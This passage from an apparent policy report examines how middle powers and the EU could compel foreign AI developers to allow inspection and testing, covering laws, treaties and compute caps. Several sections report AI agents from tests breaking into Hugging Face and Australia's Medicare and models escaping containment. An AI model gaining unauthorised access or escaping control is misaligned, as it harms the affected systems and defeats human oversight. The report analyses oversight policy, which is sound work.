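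This right of entry has two limits. First, it applies to AI systems, the products built on models, and not to general-purpose models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 75* page covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, so Alder's chatbot would qualify, and an inspection of it might well turn up records about the model. Second, the premises must be "located in the Union". If Alder has a sales office in Dublin and a laboratory in San Francisco, inspectors can seal the filing cabinets in Dublin, but Alder may never have run a cyberattack test there. For anything in San Francisco, they depend on Alder answering a request.

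Officials also may not use information from these inspections for purposes outside the Act. Kenya or Canada therefore could not count on receiving it, even if it concerned a model on sale in both countries.

### Models that stay inside the company

The law's coverage of a model that Alder never sells is less clear. In its answers on *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission says that a developer can count as having put a model on the market by building it into its own system. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, Alder could not avoid the rules simply by reserving its strongest model for its own engineers.

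However, gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes another passage of the law that excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Alder could argue, perhaps correctly, that its unreleased model was still in development. Because OpenAI sells other models in Europe, the Commission can ask it about the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test, but it is uncertain whether those sales would also let the Commission demand access to an unreleased model.

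An authority has a better chance of compelling access to a laboratory in its own jurisdiction. California requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, but this gives foreign governments no right to see the assessments.

### Companies that leave

The EU AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, so a developer that never sells in Europe has no duties under it. A developer that leaves the European market could still be fined for earlier breaches, but the Commission would have difficulty collecting the fine from a company with no European assets. The Commission's strongest measure, a ban on sale, would have no effect on a company that had already stopped selling there.

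Even if Alder left the EU market, a thief who stole its model, or its own escaped agents, could attack a hospital in Lyon. EU law gives officials the most power over companies that want European business, which are often the most willing to cooperate anyway.

### Powers in other middle powers

South Korea's law comes closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users. Large companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country. If the science ministry suspects a breach, it can demand records and send officials to examine them on business premises, but these powers don't extend to testing the model. The law's special safety duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars,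 and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. A fine of that size is negligible for a frontier developer, although bad publicity or a corrective order might matter more.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, and it requires companies to cooperate. A foreign developer that ignored the guidance would risk its reputation and its relations with the Japanese government.

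Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have let a minister demand records and order audits, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Australia's government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, then decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. By contrast, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom demand information from social networks and search engines with British users, including foreign companies, and require them to carry out tests. Ofcom can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, a higher limit than the EU sets for AI models. Parliament could give the institute similar powers, so the institute's dependence on Anthropic's goodwill is a political choice.

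| Jurisdiction | What it can demand of a foreign AI developer | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Records, tests of the model, entry to premises in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover for refusing records or tests; a ban on sale |
| South Korea | Records, entry to business premises | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won |
| Japan | Cooperation with investigations | None |
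| Britain | Nothing under AI law; the institute relies on agreements | None |
| Canada | Nothing under a general AI law | None |
| Australia | Nothing under a general AI law | None |

### Australia and the Medicare breach

A country without an AI law can still question a foreign company by other means. Australia needed those means in 2026, after Prime Minister Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing examined the breach in October.

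Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, and either house can punish refusal as contempt, with up to six months in prison for a person or a fine of up to 25,000 Australian dollars for a company. But a summons has little force outside Australia, so it can reach a company's Sydney office but not an engineer in San Francisco who knows what an AI agent did. A Canadian parliamentary committee had the same problem in 2019, when it summoned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and he did not come. The committee could only leave the summons open in case he visited Canada.

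Regulators have somewhat better tools. Australia's privacy commissioner can demand documents from foreign companies that do business in the country. In 2023 the country's online safety regulator fined the social network X 610,500 Australian dollars for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. X challenged the penalty and lost in the Federal Court the next year. A foreign company may therefore have to answer specific questions under Australian law, at least if it has a business there to protect. None of these powers would let officials rerun the agent to see how it got in, which is what they would most want to know after a breach.

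### The right to sell as a substitute for a treaty

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, President Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris declaration before entering markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica.

The idea solves a legal problem. An inspector may not enter a laboratory in California unless American law or the company permits it, and states usually grant that permission by treaty. But a government can set conditions for sales on its own territory without anyone's consent. It can require Alder to let testers examine its model, wherever the model is, as a condition of selling in the country, and Alder agrees because it wants the customers.

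The American drug regulator already works this way. It has no right to enter a factory in India, but it can block medicines from a factory that refuses inspection. The United States used similar leverage over China, which had kept American inspectors from examining the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares if the obstruction continued. Beijing agreed to admit inspectors in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator reported complete access. The threat worked by changing the Chinese government's calculation, since the companies could not have opened the records without its permission.

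Macron's version is much weaker, because Alder could sign the Paris declaration, enter the market and still turn away a particular evaluator. The condition would mainly pressure companies that had not signed, as Google and Meta had not at the launch. France also cannot impose it alone, because the AI Act generally prevents member states from adding restrictions on the sale of AI. Macron would have to persuade the EU, which already has a stronger condition in Article 92 of the Act.

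### Which markets are large enough

A company is more likely to accept an access condition in a larger market. Suppose a fictional company, Alder, keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit, and giving testers full access would cost it 150 million euros a year in staff time, delays and the risk of leaks. It will accept that condition if selling in the market brings in more than 500 million euros a year, because its profit there would then exceed the cost.

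| Market | Alder's yearly revenue there | Profit | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bloc | €4 billion | €1.2 billion | Accept |
| A mid-sized country | €800 million | €240 million | Accept |
| A small country | €100 million | €30 million | Leave |
| Ten small countries, one shared evaluation | €1 billion | €300 million | Accept |

The cost of access is the hardest figure to estimate. If Alder feared that a leak of its weights would destroy the business, it might leave even the large bloc. The fourth row depends on the ten countries accepting the same test, because ten separate evaluations at 150 million euros each would cost far more than the profit.

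The EU, with about 450 million mostly prosperous people, is the only middle power that clearly has both the market and the law to impose conditions of sale on developers. Japan and Britain could probably impose a condition if it were not too burdensome. India has the users, but they bring in less revenue per person. South Korea, Canada and Australia would run a greater risk of losing the product. Those three countries plus Britain and Japan have around 310 million people, so a joint condition would be hard for a developer to ignore. Barbados's prime minister wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, but the country could not credibly threaten to block sales.

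Pooling would require the governments to agree on tests, who runs them and how to share the results. The Call gives an institution much the same tasks, but a group of buyers could begin without the United States or China.

The United States could still undermine such an arrangement, as its June order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models showed. Buyers have no leverage over a company whose own government forbids it to sell. Washington could also prohibit a developer from giving its weights to foreign testers, and the company would then have to break American law or lose the market. Macron warned after the June order that American companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). That is a fair point about the long run, but a hospital that depends on the model would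 be harmed before the company was.

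## Why compelled access is missing from the international texts

The EU can fine a developer for keeping its model from testers, so the eight EU governments and the European Commission that signed the Call cannot object to compulsion as such. Yet the Call includes no right to compel access abroad. According to other outlets' accounts of their interviews with POLITICO and the Norwegian newspaper VG, neither of the Call's sponsors explained the omission. The evidence therefore consists of what officials said about related questions and who signed which text. Signatures are the weaker evidence, because a leader can sign or decline to sign for many reasons.

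Six explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | How it would keep compelled access out | Pattern to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only a home state can let inspectors in | The weakest texts are those a home state helped to write |
| Dependence | Governments fear losing American models, chips or protection | The most dependent governments ask for least |
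| Developers at home | A right to enter foreign laboratories would apply to domestic ones too | Governments with developers hold back |
| Broad wording | Sponsors leave out whatever would cost them signatures | Texts with few signatories are stronger |
| Technical doubt | Governments will not demand checks that may not work | Verification is missing as well as access |
| Existing routes | Governments prefer current forums and their own laws | Compelled access appears in domestic law |

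### Only home states can let inspectors in

An international inspector can enter a laboratory in California only if American law or the company allows it. In the nuclear case, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which placed inspections mainly on weaker states without nuclear weapons. The two superpowers could offer those states reactors, fuel and, for their allies, military protection. For AI, middle powers would be asking the two strongest states to open laboratories that both regard as strategic assets, with much less to offer in return.

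Great powers have accepted foreign inspectors when they could send their own in return. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. China could offer the United States a similar exchange in AI, but Norway could not, because it has no frontier laboratory that American inspectors would want to visit.

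The texts fit this explanation fairly well. The United States took part in eight joint texts between 2023 and June 2026, none of which mention verification. It took no part in the Call or the Paris declaration, which both mention it. However, the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which the United States also declined to sign, was no stronger on verification than the Seoul texts. The Call and the Paris declaration also followed the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the incidents or the absence of the United States led to their stronger language.

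The need for consent only partly explains why the Call leaves out compelled access, because the signatories could still have publicly asked the United States and China to admit inspectors, even if both refused. Judging by the timing, they probably saw little to gain from asking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected "global governance" of AI a year earlier, and President Stubb of Finland still hoped to bring both countries in. Norway's digital minister's defense of the Call as the only option for a country without the leading companies is consistent with this explanation.

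This is the strongest of the six explanations. It fully explains why the texts contain no right of entry, but only partly explains why nobody requested one.

### Dependence on American models, chips and security

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). A government that relies on American technology and military protection might avoid talk of inspecting American companies for fear of losing both.

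By the summer of 2026, governments had reason to worry about access to frontier models. UN Today pointed out that Anthropic alone had chosen the first recipients of Claude Mythos Preview, about 40 technology firms and a few institutions. In June, the US government imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both models stayed suspended for several weeks. US officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they thought the model had similar abilities.

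The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) describes the June order as a directive to block foreign nationals from the two models. While the order stood, Anthropic presumably could not have shown either model to an inspector from Oslo without breaking American law, even if a treaty among middle powers required it to.

People talked more about dependence after the order, though we would expect less talk if dependence kept governments quiet. The remedies they proposed did not include inspection. The European AI Forum demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty, complaining that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* said the suspension had confirmed Europe's worries and given Brussels a new reason to seek technological independence. It recommended a transatlantic forum where governments could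 settle such disputes. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister said that Europe's freedom in the age of AI would depend on capacity, competition and control, and began with computing.

A government that fears losing its hospitals' software wants a guaranteed supply or a supplier of its own, and a right to inspect the American model behind that software would provide neither. Dependence may therefore have reduced the demand for inspection without any intimidation, because ministers spent their limited time and money on supply.

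The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and computing power that AI requires. Membership in the group evidently did not stop governments from signing the Call, and it does not predict which ones did. Finland and Norway had both joined before they launched the Call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also members, and they signed on the first day. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea are members too, but none of them was on the first list of signatories.

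Dependence on the United States could still have influenced what the nine members were willing to ask for, since none of them asked for a right of entry, but no other signatory did either. Canada is harder to explain this way, because it depends on the United States for trade and defence as much as any country does, and Mark Carney signed both the Call and the Paris declaration. Dependence probably explains where governments put their effort better than it explains the wording of the texts.

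### Developers at home

An international body with the right to enter Anthropic's offices would presumably also have the right to enter Mistral's in Paris and Cohere's in Toronto. Governments with a company to protect would then have a reason not to support compelled access.

In November 2023, during the negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models on which other AI products are built. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first. The French company Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, had lobbied against the rules. The final Act included binding rules, and the European Commission can now demand access to a French model. But the joint paper is good evidence that the three governments preferred not to expose their own companies to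 compulsion when they had the choice.

The pattern among signatories is less clear. Finland and Norway, which launched the Call, have no frontier developer. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Italy all have AI developers of some size, and none was on the first list of signatories. Yet Germany signed, less than three years after joining the paper against binding rules, and so did Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which both have their own model developers. Carney's government later announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere that autumn, according to Global News. Carney may have been comfortable signing the Call because nothing in it could oblige Cohere to admit anyone.

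The Paris declaration fits the explanation better, because companies signed it. Six of the ten companies listed in Sabah come from middle powers: Black Forest Labs from Germany, Cohere from Canada, Domyn from Italy, Mistral AI from France, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. A firm duty to admit evaluators would have applied to them as well as to OpenAI, so they had a motive to press for the softer wording, but it is a guess that any of them did.

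More governments may soon have AI models of their own to protect. France, Germany and the European Commission planned a European Frontier AI Initiative for early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, expected it to be the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world. A government that pays for a model may be more willing to let inspectors see it, since it has no shareholders to satisfy, but it may also be more protective if it sees the model as a national asset.

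A capability or compute threshold would remove much of the difficulty. If inspection began at 10^26 operations, most developers in middle powers would be exempt for now. No government proposed such a threshold in the texts, so protecting companies was probably not the main obstacle. Protecting companies seems a good explanation for France's position but a weak one for that of the Call's signatories.

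### Wording that many governments could sign

The best direct evidence about the drafting is Stubb's remark to POLITICO that he had kept the options open because some people had reservations about the UN. DCNews, which relayed the interview in Romanian in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, took this as a reference to the White House.

Stubb was talking about the institution's form, not its powers. He said he preferred something like the IAEA, which has inspectors, but we can only infer that he gave up inspectors to win signatures. The inference is natural, since a leader who would not risk naming the UN would be unlikely to risk mentioning a right of entry.

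Campaigners have made the same calculation. An organiser of the Global Call for AI Red Lines said afterwards that including a specific red line in the text would probably have killed the project. Even the core team had not agreed on how to word one.

Sponsors may weaken texts to attract signatures, but that seems to explain only part of why compelled access is missing, because smaller groups did not always write stronger texts. The ten countries behind the Bletchley testing statement promised more than the 90 at New Delhi, but the G7 leaders at Évian wrote almost nothing about frontier models. Six governments signed the Paris declaration in November without asking for a right of entry, and Britain and Norway did not mention one in their joint statement.

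The number of governments thus affects the strength of the wording on testing, but groups of every size have left out compelled access. In Paris the companies' signatures may have mattered more than the governments'. BetaKit says the firms committed to permit "some independent testing", and a developer will sign that more readily than a promise to admit anyone who asks.

Stubb and Støre's caution is good evidence of why the Call is vague, but it does not explain why earlier texts, with different authors and aims, also lack compelled access.

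### Doubts about whether the checks work

A government might reasonably hesitate to demand inspections if inspectors could not reach a reliable conclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties on advanced AI and found that researchers generally consider model evaluation an immature science. Rewording a test question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. Britain's testing institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

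Scholefield and colleagues also relay an argument that failing a test of dangerous biological knowledge is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing is that it is dangerous. If Alder's model fails, it is probably safe in that respect, but if it passes, it may still be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. A government that wanted to restrict Alder would need a more convincing test, such as a controlled trial in which only some novices had the model's help. Other researchers would avoid the problem by requiring the developer to show that its model is safe, so that any remaining uncertainty would count against Alder.

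Technical doubt is a poor explanation for the missing right of access, though it may explain the cautious verb in "enable verification". Verification is the difficult part and access is only permission to look, so someone who doubted the science would leave out verification first. The Call includes verification and leaves out access. The EU also gave its officials access powers despite the same scientific doubts. An immature test is a reason to want more access, because testers learn about its faults by using it on the best models.

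Officials have seldom given this reason either. Kratsios did at the Security Council, but he was speaking for a home state that opposes a global body anyway. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has doubts about an IAEA for AI, but he does not speak for any government that signed the Call. Of the six explanations, this one has the least support.

### Existing forums and domestic law

Støre, a drafter himself, has said he wants the subject negotiated in the G7 and under Britain's G20 presidency.

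Other governments also tended to work through existing forums. Carney and Macron agreed in June, ahead of the Évian summit, to "ensure robust coordination on AI safety" among France's priorities for the G7, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) records that the two countries' AI ministers met in February and pointed to their close cooperation in multilateral forums such as the OECD. Seven months later, both governments signed the Call. None of these forums has inspectors, but each already has members, staff and a calendar, which a new agency would lack.

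Speed is a weaker reason to rely on existing bodies than it seems. A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal recalls that governments quickly set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in 1989. In both cases they started with the problem and then decided what the new body had to do. The official sees the lack of comparable AI regulators as the real obstacle. The Basel Committee on banking works because its members send officials with similar jobs, but few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate companies.

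The other half of the explanation, that governments preferred to compel access through domestic law, fits only some signatories. If they did, their own laws should provide for it. This is true of the eight EU members that signed the Call at its launch, since the Commission acts for them, but not of the other twelve countries as a group. Australia and Canada have no general AI law with such a power, and a country the size of Iceland or Moldova could not make a foreign developer obey one.

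Canada may prefer agreements to rules, both at home and abroad. Its AI minister recently negotiated a voluntary deal with companies on noise and pollution from data centres. "The prime minister doesn't seem to like actual regulators," Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News after the Paris declaration.

AlgorithmWatch wanted governments to enforce existing law instead of negotiating a treaty, but no signatory has publicly given this as its reason for leaving out compelled access. A preference for familiar forums explains the slow pace and the lack of an inspection agency. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a right to compel access, because the G7 could have written one into its own texts.

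### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The Call says that capable systems have been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", so its signatories evidently had in mind the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July.

Accounts differ on how much AI companies influenced the Call. Støre told VG that he and Stubb had acted on concerns expressed by representatives of AI companies, according to Anews. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* says reports of what the newest systems could do prompted Støre and Stubb to act. Both may be right, as the company representatives were worried partly by the same events. Guterres welcomed the Call together with a brief on the loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

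Verification appeared in a joint text about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents are a likely cause, but there are other possible explanations. Finland and Norway had not written the earlier texts, and the June export order had just shown how little control other countries had over American models.

The companies' staff had also made the word safer to use. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because a less careful rival would overtake it. The laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could be used to check whether everyone was slowing down, since a company has an interest in verification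 if its rivals are subject to it too.

The companies did not ask for a foreign government to have a right of entry, and the incidents did not clearly show a need for one. The models broke out during testing, so the first remedies were better containment, prompt reporting and a way to shut a model down. Governments and companies put the last two into the Paris declaration. OpenAI had also come forward on its own, which made it easier to treat the company as a partner.

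The Hugging Face case is still a good argument for compelled access after an incident. Nolan reports that Hugging Face found the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. A duty to report would not have helped during that time, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. Once the source was known, the victim's government would have wanted to read the logs. Australia was in the same position after the Medicare breach.

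None of the 2026 texts includes an AI equivalent of civil aviation's rule for crash investigations. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes opens the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives to take part. Governments accept this rule because any of them may need it one day. A comparable rule for AI would let Australia investigate an agent that had entered an Australian system and would require the developer's home state to help. It would impose far less on the United States than routine inspection, although Washington might still refuse to release the logs of a model it considered sensitive.

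### Proposals for acting without the home states

Most draft treaties published by researchers assume that the United States and China will join. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes one based partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues report that it would limit training a model to 10^21 operations, a cap the parties would review at least once a year, and that other proposals set limits as high as 10^25. The developer in the earlier worked example, with 100,000 chips, would reach 10^21 operations in 29 seconds and 10^25 in just over three days.

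The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt progress towards AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It includes a very strong form of compelled access, under which inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first and could also carry out challenge inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

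Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, run by a council whose first members would be the United States and China. They argue that the halt must cover every country because, by their estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

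If middle powers adopted the draft treaty (2025) only among themselves, they would be monitoring sites such as university clusters in Helsinki while the world's largest training runs continued elsewhere. Article I would also commit members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in countries outside the agreement. If the United States stayed outside, its allies would be promising not to obstruct such measures against it.

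Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty closer to what middle powers already have. It would require audits of a developer's models, its security and how the company is run once training passed a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Britain, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada all have an institute or something similar, but none can order a pause. Under the treaty, such an order would bind Mistral if France had joined, but OpenAI could ignore it for as long as the United States stayed out.

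A looser idea is an agreement modelled on the Paris climate accord. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* suggests common definitions, thresholds for closer scrutiny and mandatory incident reports. It adds limits and verification because governments trust each other less on AI. States can join such an agreement at different speeds, but they can also leave it, as the United States has twice left the climate accord.

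Other researchers propose that middle powers build their own frontier models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and its partners could pool enough computing power to do this within a few years, although keeping up with the leaders would take significantly more investment. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A coalition with its own model would depend less on American goodwill and have something to offer in exchange for inspecting others. This route is slow and expensive, and the partners would first have to agree on inspecting their own project.

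The obvious objection to all of these is that an inspectorate without the home states would have little to inspect. If the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, inspectors could examine only about a tenth of it, and probably none of the models that most worry the participating governments.

That is mostly right, but it overlooks the data centres that American companies build on the coalition's own territory. In 2025 OpenAI announced projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries later signed the Call. Either government could make inspection a condition of operating there, as it can for any factory. Inspectors would see the hardware, the power use and perhaps the workload, although the developer could keep its most sensitive training at home and Washington could attach its own conditions to chip exports.

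Middle powers also make some of the things the home states need. The Netherlands, a signatory of both documents, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory. These countries could in principle sell only to buyers that accept inspection. But the Dutch government has restricted sales of the machines to China under American pressure, and the United States would have many ways to retaliate if the Dutch restricted sales to American customers.

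Middle powers already inspect one another's nuclear sites. Six states founded Euratom, the European nuclear body, in 1957. Its inspectors have a right of access to places, data and people, and it can go to court if someone refuses. France accepts these inspections of its civil nuclear material although it has nuclear weapons. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. In both cases, neighbours wanted reassurance about one another. Canada and Germany have no comparable fear of each other's AI laboratories, so they would gain less from the visits than from the trained staff and agreed procedures.

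Middle powers can also write a treaty without the great powers. Canada and Norway led the negotiations on the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members can send a fact-finding mission to another member suspected of breaking the convention. Many governments outside the treaty also cut back their use of mines, so a coalition's rules can influence countries that have not accepted them. But Finland, one of the Call's two sponsors, withdrew from the convention in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. Members of an AI treaty that left out the most powerful developers could face the same pressure to withdraw, especially if they had given up models or chips that countries outside the treaty still had.
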